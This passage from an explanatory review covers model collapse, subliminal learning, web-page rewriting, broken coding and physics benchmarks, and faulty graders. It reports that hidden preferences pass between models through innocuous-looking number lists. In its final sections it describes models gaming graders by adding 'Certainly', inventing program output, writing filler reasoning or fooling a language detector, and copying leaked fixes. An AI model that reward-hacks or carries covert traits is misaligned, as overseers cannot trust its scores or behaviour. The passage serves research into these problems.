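The 24 percent includes pages that a person wrote and a model polished, so the share of text that models wrote from scratch must be lower. Visokay and colleagues also cite a count by the company Graphite, in which the machine-written share of new English articles levelled off between early 2025 and early 2026. Both findings can be true, because the machine-written share of all pages keeps rising as new pages are added to older ones.

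Developers also add such text on purpose. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026), from the telecoms company KT, reports that about 14 percent of the models' training data was machine-made. Good Korean text is scarce, so KT had models translate English documents and write textbook-style pages on subjects the collected text covered thinly.

### Training only on the last model's output

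Ilia Shumailov and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on this feedback, published in *Nature* in 2024 as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a model on real data, had it generate a new dataset, trained the next model on that dataset alone, and repeated the cycle. They did this with language models, image generators and simple statistical models. Unusual examples disappeared first, and the output eventually became narrow and no longer resembled the original data. *Context Collapse* (2026) calls these two stages early and late collapse.

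The simplest version of the cycle uses a normal distribution, or bell curve, in place of a model. Suppose the true curve has mean μ and variance σ². Someone draws *n* samples and fits a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those samples most probable. The best mean is the samples' average, x̄, and the best variance is their average squared distance from x̄. But x̄ sits closer to the samples than the true mean does:

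Σ(x − μ)² = Σ(x − x̄)² + *n*(x̄ − μ)².

The left side is *n*σ² on average. The last term is σ² on average, because the average of *n* samples has variance σ²/*n*. That leaves (*n* − 1)σ² for the middle term, so the fitted variance is on average (1 − 1/*n*)σ². If the next *n* samples come from the fitted curve, the variance shrinks by the same fraction on average in the next fit. With 100 samples per round, the expected variance after 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the original, or about 37 percent.

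Suppose the samples are heights with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 37 percent of the original, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6 cm. Even if the mean stayed at 170 cm, the share of people over 195 cm would fall from one in 160 to one in 55,000. But the variance that the curve loses becomes uncertainty about its mean, which is typically off by about 8 cm by then. A typical run has only about 13 percent of its variance left, and a few runs that stay wide pull the average up to 37 percent.

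Statisticians usually correct the shrinkage by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the curve still collapses with this correction. The correction keeps the average variance over many runs constant, but each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a 10 percent rise followed by a 10 percent fall leaves 99 percent of the original.

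Suresh and colleagues also worked out how long collapse takes. For the bell curve, the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples, so a fit to a million samples would last about 10,000 times as long as a fit to 100. In a simple model of word frequencies, a word that occurs once in the original text has a 37 percent chance of vanishing in the first round, while a word that occurs 1,000 times is almost certain to survive 100 rounds. They conclude that models would lose common words slowly, provided that the models estimate frequencies about as well as these methods do.

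### Keeping the original data

The 2024 experiments discarded the old data at every round. In practice, training sets mostly grow, and human text from 2015 is still available in 2026. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested both replacing the old data and adding to it.

They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote as many stories as the original collection held. When those stories replaced the previous data, the loss on the original kind of story rose round after round. By the eighth round, the largest model was writing sentences such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant, twice would measure how much she lovedk." When the new stories joined the old ones, the loss stayed level or fell. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the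 "real" data in this experiment was machine-written too.)

The growing collection also gave later models more text to train on, which could have explained the difference. The researchers checked this by replacing the data with increasingly large amounts of generated text. The models still got worse, but more slowly.

The bell curve behaves in the same way. If all the samples stay in the pool, the batch added in round *s* makes up 1/*s* of it and shifts the mean only 1/*s* as much as it would if it replaced the pool. The variance lost equals the squared drift of the mean, so the fraction lost in that round is 1/(*n* × *s*²) instead of 1/*n*. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so with 100 samples per round the curve never loses more than about 1.6 percent of its variance.

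| Rounds | Last fit's samples only | Last fit's samples only, 100 more each round | All samples kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 97.1% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 94.9% | 98.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 92.8% | 98.4% |

(The figures are the expected variance left, as a share of the original.)

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result for linear models, whose error grows without limit when new data replace the old but stays below a fixed ceiling when new data are added to the old. Models that generate molecular shapes also held steady when the data accumulated. For models that generate face photographs, error rose slowly even when all the photographs stayed in the training data, and the faces lost details such as glasses. Keeping the old data can therefore slow collapse without stopping it.

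A ceiling on the error also doesn't mean that the model improves. A thousand rounds of generated samples add no information about the true bell curve beyond what the first 100 real samples contained. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies what happens when each new batch also contains some real samples and nobody can tell which they are. The fitted curve then approaches the true one for any fixed share of real data, however small. As long as less than half of each batch is generated, the estimated mean improves at the usual rate, and halving its squared error takes about twice as much data. With 90 percent generated, it takes about 32 times as much.

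*Context Collapse* cites a much more pessimistic theoretical result, in which as little as 0.1 percent of generated data can halt a model's progress. The two results probably differ because they assume different sources of generated data. Turgeman and Tirer refit the generator in every round, so its faults fade as the fit improves. If a generator instead has a fixed fault *b* and supplies one sample in a thousand, the average stays off by *b*/1,000 no matter how much data is added. This error limits the model's progress, but it becomes the main source of error only once the model is very good.

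### A preference passed on in lists of numbers

Model collapse is visible in the data as missing variety or nonsense. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a problem that inspecting the data did not reveal. They gave a teacher model a trait such as a love of owls, often through its system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before a user's question. They then asked it to continue lists of numbers like "845, 778, 982" and deleted every answer that contained anything other than properly formatted numbers. They fine-tuned a student model, a copy of the same original model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's favourite more often than it had before the fine-tuning.

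A model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, shows how this can happen. Its preference for owls is *a*, its preference for the digit 7 is *a* + *b*, and both parameters start at 0 in the teacher and the student. The owl instruction raises the teacher's *a* to 1, so the teacher also writes more 7s. Training the student to write 7s as often as the teacher raises *a* and *b* equally until each reaches one half. The student then matches the teacher's preference for 7s and has half the teacher's preference for owls. In a model of a different design, the preference for 7s might depend on other parameters, and training on the numbers would not change its preference for owls. In the number experiments of Cloud and colleagues, the trait passed on only when teacher and student shared the same starting model or behaved very similarly.

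Other researchers have repeated the result with openly available models, and the effect varies widely. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) tested preferences for animals, actors and politicians. One Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for a student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher. Ministral showed almost no effect, and Qwen students whose teachers favored dogs or elephants named those animals less often than the control students did. A simple classifier trained to tell the numbers of the teacher that favored pandas from ordinary ones had an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing.

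Testing the student only for the teacher's trait can also miss the transfer. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher's trait often appears in the student as a similar but different one.

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for owls down three chains of ten generations of Qwen, using only numbers as training data. Each generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained on numbers its predecessor had produced. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals, the first students in 56 percent and the tenth generation in 21 percent. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. Without the default system prompt, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls altogether. Its internal numbers were still shifted in the teachers' direction, and adding that shift to the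 original model made it talk about owls with or without the prompt. The three chains are not typical, because the researchers chose two of the teachers for producing many answers that passed the filter.

### Whether the fine-tuning method is the cause

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular fine-tuning method that uses relatively few computing resources. LoRA freezes the model's original parameters and trains a small correction to each large table of them. Each correction is the product of two thin tables, whose width is called the rank. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers, a correction of rank 8 has 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million.

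Nief and colleagues varied the rank while training Qwen to prefer wolves. Before training, 8.9 percent of the model's answers mentioned wolves. After training, the share was 1 percent at rank 2, 21 percent at rank 8, 50 percent at rank 32 and 10 percent at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the parameters, and largely disappeared when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training. Nief and colleagues suggest that at some ranks the easiest way for the student to match the teacher's digits is to take on its preference. A student with more adjustable parameters can presumably match the digits in another way.

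LoRA makes a weak signal easier for a student to pick up, but a strong signal gets through without it. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) gave the teacher its trait by adding a fixed direction to its internal state instead of using a prompt. The trait then passed to students under full fine-tuning in four different models. With prompted teachers, only one of the four showed a meaningful effect. Morgulis and Hewitt also cite a 2026 study by Feng, who found the effect at every LoRA rank after adjusting the size of the training steps and the amount of data for each one. These findings weaken the Ministral result, since van der Weijden and colleagues tried only rank 8, where Nief and colleagues found a weak effect for some animals even in Qwen.

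Cloud and colleagues found the most reliable transfer in models they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not publish its fine-tuning method, so nobody outside the company can settle the question for those models.

Morgulis and Hewitt also showed that the hidden trait can be recovered from the numbers. They froze the original model and trained a single direction to reproduce the teacher's numbers. This direction closely matched the one they had given the teacher, and when they added it to the model, its answers revealed the trait. So a developer who has the teacher's original model can search for a hidden trait, at least when the trait is a simple direction, but someone who has only the lists of numbers probably can't.

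### Rewriting web pages with a model

Generated text can also improve a model, particularly when it is based on something a person wrote. Developers can have a model rewrite a web page more clearly, or as questions and answers, before training on it. The facts come from the page and the wording from the model, whereas in the collapse experiments the model supplied everything. Developers hope to use this method to recover some of the pages that quality filters discard.

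Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2026), in *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier*, tested how much the original page matters. They took 10 billion tokens of Portuguese web pages that a classifier had rated educational and 10 billion tokens of pages it had rated poorly. A 7-billion-parameter model rewrote each page in four styles: simple, encyclopaedic, technical, and question and answer. The researchers then continued training two mainly English models on each collection, with and without the rewrites, and scored them on 44 Portuguese tasks, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The table shows each model's best score.

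| Training text | 7 billion parameters | 1.1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Good pages and rewrites | 41.0 | 15.1 |
| Good pages only | 38.5 | 13.7 |
| Poor pages and rewrites | 35.8 | 13.8 |
| Poor pages only | 35.2 | 15.1 |

For the larger model, rewriting the poor pages added about half a point, which could easily be chance because Almeida and colleagues trained each model only once. Rewriting the good pages added 3.4 points by the end of training. Trained on poor pages, the smaller model did better without the rewrites. Part of any gain may come from the variety that rewrites add, since the models without them were trained on the same 10 billion tokens four times.

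This is weak support for rewriting poor pages. A likely reason is that a rewrite can repair clumsy sentences but can't add facts that the page never had. However, in REWIRE, a 2025 study of English text that Almeida and colleagues cite, rewritten versions of pages that filters would have discarded gave consistent improvements when mixed with good pages. The two studies differ in language, rewriting model and amount of text, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

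Rewriting can also introduce errors. On general knowledge questions, the larger model scored 48.2 with the good pages alone and 44.8 with the rewrites added. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the rewriting model sometimes distorted the facts.

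## Coding and physics benchmarks with broken tests

Almeida and colleagues used test scores to decide whether their rewritten pages made better training data, but such scores are only as reliable as the grader. In 2026 several teams checked well-known coding and physics benchmarks and found that the graders rejected many correct answers. The graders also accepted wrong answers, but most of these checks could not detect those errors.

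### How SWE-bench scores a model

SWE-bench, released in 2023, measures whether a model can fix bugs in real software. Each problem is based on a bug that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and a developer later fixed. The model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, and has to fix the bug. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the fix, so they catch changes that break something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

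The developers who fixed the faults also wrote the tests to check their own solutions, so a different correct solution can fail. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove problems with such tests. It had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Model developers then widely reported their scores on it when they announced new models.

### Correct repairs that failed

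The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months to early 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. The engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 problems (59.4 percent).

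In 35.5 percent of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. In one problem from pylint, a program that checks Python code, the developer's fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import a function by that name. The bug report doesn't include the name, so a working repair that uses any other name fails immediately.

In another 18.8 percent, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description left out. For example, a developer of SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three faults in one function together. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three, so models often fixed the fault described and still failed the tests.

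The 82 faulty problems are 16.4 percent of the full 500. If nobody could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent, less than three points above the best score at the time.

### Models that had seen the solutions

The limit was not firm, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, a toolkit for building websites, had added this parameter around version 4.1. It probably learned this from Django's public documentation during training.

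This is leakage, like the copied scans in the medical datasets, except that here the answers were on the public web. To investigate, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited a fix when given only the problem's number. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints. The examples prove that leakage happened, but they don't show how much it raised the scores.

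Leakage makes the problem with narrow tests worse. A model that repairs pylint from the report alone will probably pick a different function name and fail, but one that remembers the developer's fix will pass. The benchmark therefore partly measures memory on such problems. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

### The replacement had similar faults

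SWE-bench Pro has longer and harder tasks, 731 of them public. The best models' score on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and stopped recommending it on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. In one, AI agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 (27.4 percent of the benchmark) broken. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 (34.1 percent) broken. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives the example of a task whose description called for one space but whose hidden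 test expected two. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports its author's independent audit of the whole set, which found 15 to 24 percent of tasks unsolvable.

Models can pass some of the broken tasks. If the engineers were right that only 65.9 percent of the tasks were sound, a model that scored 80.3 percent must have passed broken tasks worth at least 14.4 points. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks was tests so weak that incomplete repairs passed. Even if the model passed all of those, at least five points must have come from tasks with overly strict tests or with missing or misleading instructions.

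Models may have guessed what those tests required or found the answers. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models copied the fix from the project's history. After the firm substituted another test, OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73.

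### Physics answers marked wrong

In September 2026 a team led from Yale University published a similar check of physics benchmarks, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026). Physicists examined questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed. Three of the benchmarks use exercises and exam questions from public sources, and the team tested the model on 100 questions from each. The benchmarks' graders rejected every attempt on 152 of the 300 questions. The physicists attributed only 4 of these failures to the model, 91 to graders rejecting correct answers, and 57 to faulty questions or official answers.

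One grader compares formulas by their written form. For the tension in a rope, the model answered P/(3√6), and the official answer was √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 produces the second, but the grader gave the model no credit.

The team also checked the 202 text-only physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions written by experts. The model failed 98 of them in up to five attempts. The physicists attributed 86 of these failures to the question or official answer, four to the grader and eight to the model. One question was about the ratio of two quantities that cannot be negative, but its official answer was −√2. The question's author had made an arithmetic slip, and the right answer was 2 − √2.

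Two physicists independently reviewed 196 failures across the four benchmarks and disagreed on 56 of them (28.6 percent), so a third review settled those cases. In 22 of them, one reviewer blamed the model and the other did not. The final count attributes only 12 failures to the model, so at least ten of those 22 were decided in its favour. The reviewers also saw a preliminary review written by an AI, which may have influenced them.

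### Regrading and dropping questions

After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.28 to 78.66 percent. The corrections had two parts. The team graded the answers with a better method, and it dropped the questions it judged faulty. Converting the scores into numbers of correct answers shows which part mattered. (Each score is an average over four attempts, so the numbers need not be whole.)

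| Benchmark | Correct before | Score before | Correct after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 26.5 of 100 | 26.5% | 78.5 of 87 | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 13 of 100 | 13.0% | 70 of 74 | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 83 of 100 | 83.0% | 75.5 of 82 | 92.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 95.5 of 202 | 47.3% | 91.2 of 116 | 78.7% |

Nearly all of the gain on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics came from regrading. If the team had only dropped the faulty questions, scores could not have risen above about 30 percent on PHYBench and about 18 percent on PRISM-Physics.

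On Humanity's Last Exam, almost all of the gain came from dropping questions. The physicists found only four grader errors, and correcting them would have added about two points. The number of correct answers fell slightly, probably because the model had matched the official answer to some of the dropped questions.

Dropping faulty questions is reasonable, but the team looked for faults only among the questions GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. The model had already got 104 of the remaining 116 right in an earlier run, so a high score on them was expected. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the scores before and after cover different questions, and that the model often had a correct solution to a question they dropped.

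Their best evidence comes from CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on the theory of solids and liquids. The experts reviewed every question, whether or not a model had failed it. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one. With the same grader, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0 to 87.2 percent. Some repaired questions may have become easier, since the experts often added a missing assumption.

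### What an audit of failures misses

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. The grader rejects ten of the right answers and accepts ten of the wrong ones.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 10 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 20 |

The score of 70 percent is correct because the errors cancel out. Reviewers who check only the 30 rejected answers will find the ten right ones and raise the score to 80 percent, because they miss the ten wrong answers that the grader accepted. Reviewers who check only the accepted answers will lower the score to 60 percent.

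Dropping questions can cause the same bias. Suppose 20 of the 100 questions are ambiguous and the model matches the official answer to half of them by luck. It gets 60 of the other 80 right, so it scores 70 percent. Reviewers who look only at failures will drop the ten ambiguous questions it missed and keep the ten it happened to match. The score becomes 70 out of 90, or 78 percent, while the score on the 80 sound questions is 75. (Cleaning ImageNet by discarding pictures that strong models got wrong can inflate scores in this way too.)

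### Wrong repairs that passed

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, ran stronger tests on 11,041 repairs that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, all produced by the 30 highest-ranked coding agents. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 repairs, or 19.8 percent. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, and it dropped to fifth place.

To make the stronger tests, a language model first wrote tests for relevant code that the original tests never ran. It then wrote deliberately wrong repairs that still passed, along with new tests to catch them. One problem required a change to how Django passes a password to a database program that accepts only text. The original test used a text password, but a stronger test used a number and exposed 25 repairs that did not convert it to text.

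Earlier estimates were lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8 percent of the passing repairs were wrong. *UTBoost* (2025) identified 169 wrong repairs that had passed SWE-bench Verified, and correcting the scores changed 11 of the 45 places in the benchmark's ranking. The newer tests are more thorough, but they may reject some correct repairs. A language model wrote them with the developer's fix in view, which can make tests too narrow. Yu and colleagues added a step to loosen such tests, but it probably missed some.

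OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered problems that o3 often failed, so fixing the broken tests in them would raise scores. Yu and colleagues examined only patches that had passed, so their corrections could only lower scores. A fair score would need both corrections.

### Software that audits benchmarks

Expert review is slow, so several teams now use language models to look for faults in benchmarks. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent checked 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for faults in the instructions, the test environment and the grading. For example, a task may tell a model to inspect a project's history with a program that isn't installed, or a test may reject a correct output because it lacks a final line break.

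The agent found a major fault in 25.7 percent of the tasks. The share was 13 percent in mathematics, where most answers are single numbers, and about 42 percent in both medicine and AI safety. People then checked a sample of 56 of these faults from 12 prominent benchmarks. They fully confirmed 73 percent and at least partly confirmed 91 percent. If the 73 percent rate held for all the major faults the agent found, about 19 percent of the tasks would have one.

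The agent also misses faults. It found 14 of the 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of how well models use the command line, had independently fixed. For that comparison, the agent could read records of models attempting the tasks. When it read only the task files, it caught on average about half of the major faults that it found with such records.

Dropping the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2, and it changed how models ranked. Some of that rise may be artificial, because an agent that reads failed attempts could easily mistake a difficult task for a faulty one, and dropping difficult tasks raises every model's score. Wang and colleagues report a statistical test as evidence that failed attempts did not drive the additional findings.

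A simpler tool, BenchGuard, checks a task's instructions, reference solution, grading program and environment against one another. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, used it on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine specialists had helped review. They reported 12 faults, and the benchmark's makers confirmed all of them. One task required a list of drugs written as chemical formulas, but the grading program checked for the name "Foscarnet". On 50 biology tasks that experts had already corrected, five language models together found 83 percent of the faults the experts had found, for less than $15.

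### Audits with faults of their own

In *Auditing the Audit* (July 2026), Li, Fan and Zhuang describe mistakes they made when checking five safety benchmarks with two small models. They edited the questions and measured how much the scores changed. Rewording a question should have little effect, while reversing its meaning should usually change the answer.

In one case, the audit relabelled the answer options, but the scoring program built its own version of each question and ignored the new labels. The model saw the original questions again, so its answers might have looked unusually stable. In another, a model scored 99 percent on a test of stereotypes because it almost always preferred the stereotyped sentence, which the scoring program had treated as the correct answer.

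Li and colleagues introduced a third mistake while fixing the first. Their new scoring program looked for two possible answers among the model's 50 most likely next tokens. Usually neither was there, so the program defaulted to the more common answer, which made rewording appear to have exactly zero effect. They noticed only because they inspected the program's raw output.

None of the ten pairs of model and benchmark passed Li and colleagues' final checklist. No pair could have passed, because two of the six checks did not exist yet, so this result can't be used to judge the benchmarks. The study is also a single case, so it can't show how common such mistakes are. Li and colleagues recommend that auditors publish a log of every mistake they find and how much it changed the results.

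### When a faulty grader trains the model

Developers also use graders to train models, usually with a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, the grader marks them, and training makes the answers with higher marks more likely. A faulty grader therefore changes the model as well as its score.

Random grading errors do limited harm. Suppose that, with probability *p*, a fault reverses the marks of all the answers to a question. Training then pushes the model in the right direction with probability 1 − *p* and equally hard in the wrong direction with probability *p*. The average push is 1 − 2*p* of its full size, which is 60 percent when *p* is 20 percent and zero when *p* is 50 percent. The limit for random labels with two classes is also 50 percent.

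Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs. With correct marks it scored 89.0 percent. Reversing up to 20 percent of the marks in this way lowered the score by less than one point, and reversing 30 percent lowered it by two, though the uncertainty in each score was larger than these drops. Scores dropped substantially at 40 percent. Errors made separately on each answer did more harm, lowering the score by about four points at a rate of 10 percent.

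Systematic errors can be much worse. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers using graders they had deliberately damaged. One grader accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another accepted any answer containing "python". Gupta and Joshi (2026) report the final accuracy in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies.

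| Grader | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct | 85.6% |
| Also accepts any answer with "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Also accepts any answer with "python" | 0.6% |

With "Certainly", the model added the word before its usual working. Soon almost every answer got full marks, so the marks no longer separated right answers from wrong ones and learning stalled. With "python", the model learned to write a program and then make up the program's output. Training rewarded this habit over careful arithmetic, and the model lost the ability it started with.

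Wrong rejections did less damage, even when they were systematic. When a grader rejected every answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and the other learned to fool the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic. A model still has to be right to earn a mark from such a grader, whereas a grader that accepts wrong answers gives it an easier way to earn marks.

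The initial error rate was a poor predictor of the outcome. When the grader accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer, learning stalled early. Accepting them on only one side caused fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, probably because training pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low. Using a correct grader at every tenth step largely fixed the stalled runs, though the "python" run needed one at every second step.

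Similar failures occur with real graders, whose errors developers don't choose. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the grader was a language model that could be fooled by openings that sounded like reasoning. By the end of training, 94 percent of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another study they cite, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into blank answers that the grader accepted.

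Wrong reference answers also reach the model this way. In *OptiMind*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied problems such as planning deliveries at the lowest cost. They found faults in 41 to 51 percent of the items in three benchmarks, and the same model's accuracy rose from 40–60 percent to 70–90 percent after they corrected the items. When they regenerated the solutions in a related training set, 602 of 2,700 final answers changed. Training on the original answers would have rewarded the model for repeating any that were wrong.

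Software tests are likely to accept some wrong solutions, as the SWE-bench repairs showed. But a weakness in the tests does little harm unless a model finds and exploits it. In one study in the survey, weak tests raised training scores by 8.4 points, while accuracy on new problems barely changed.
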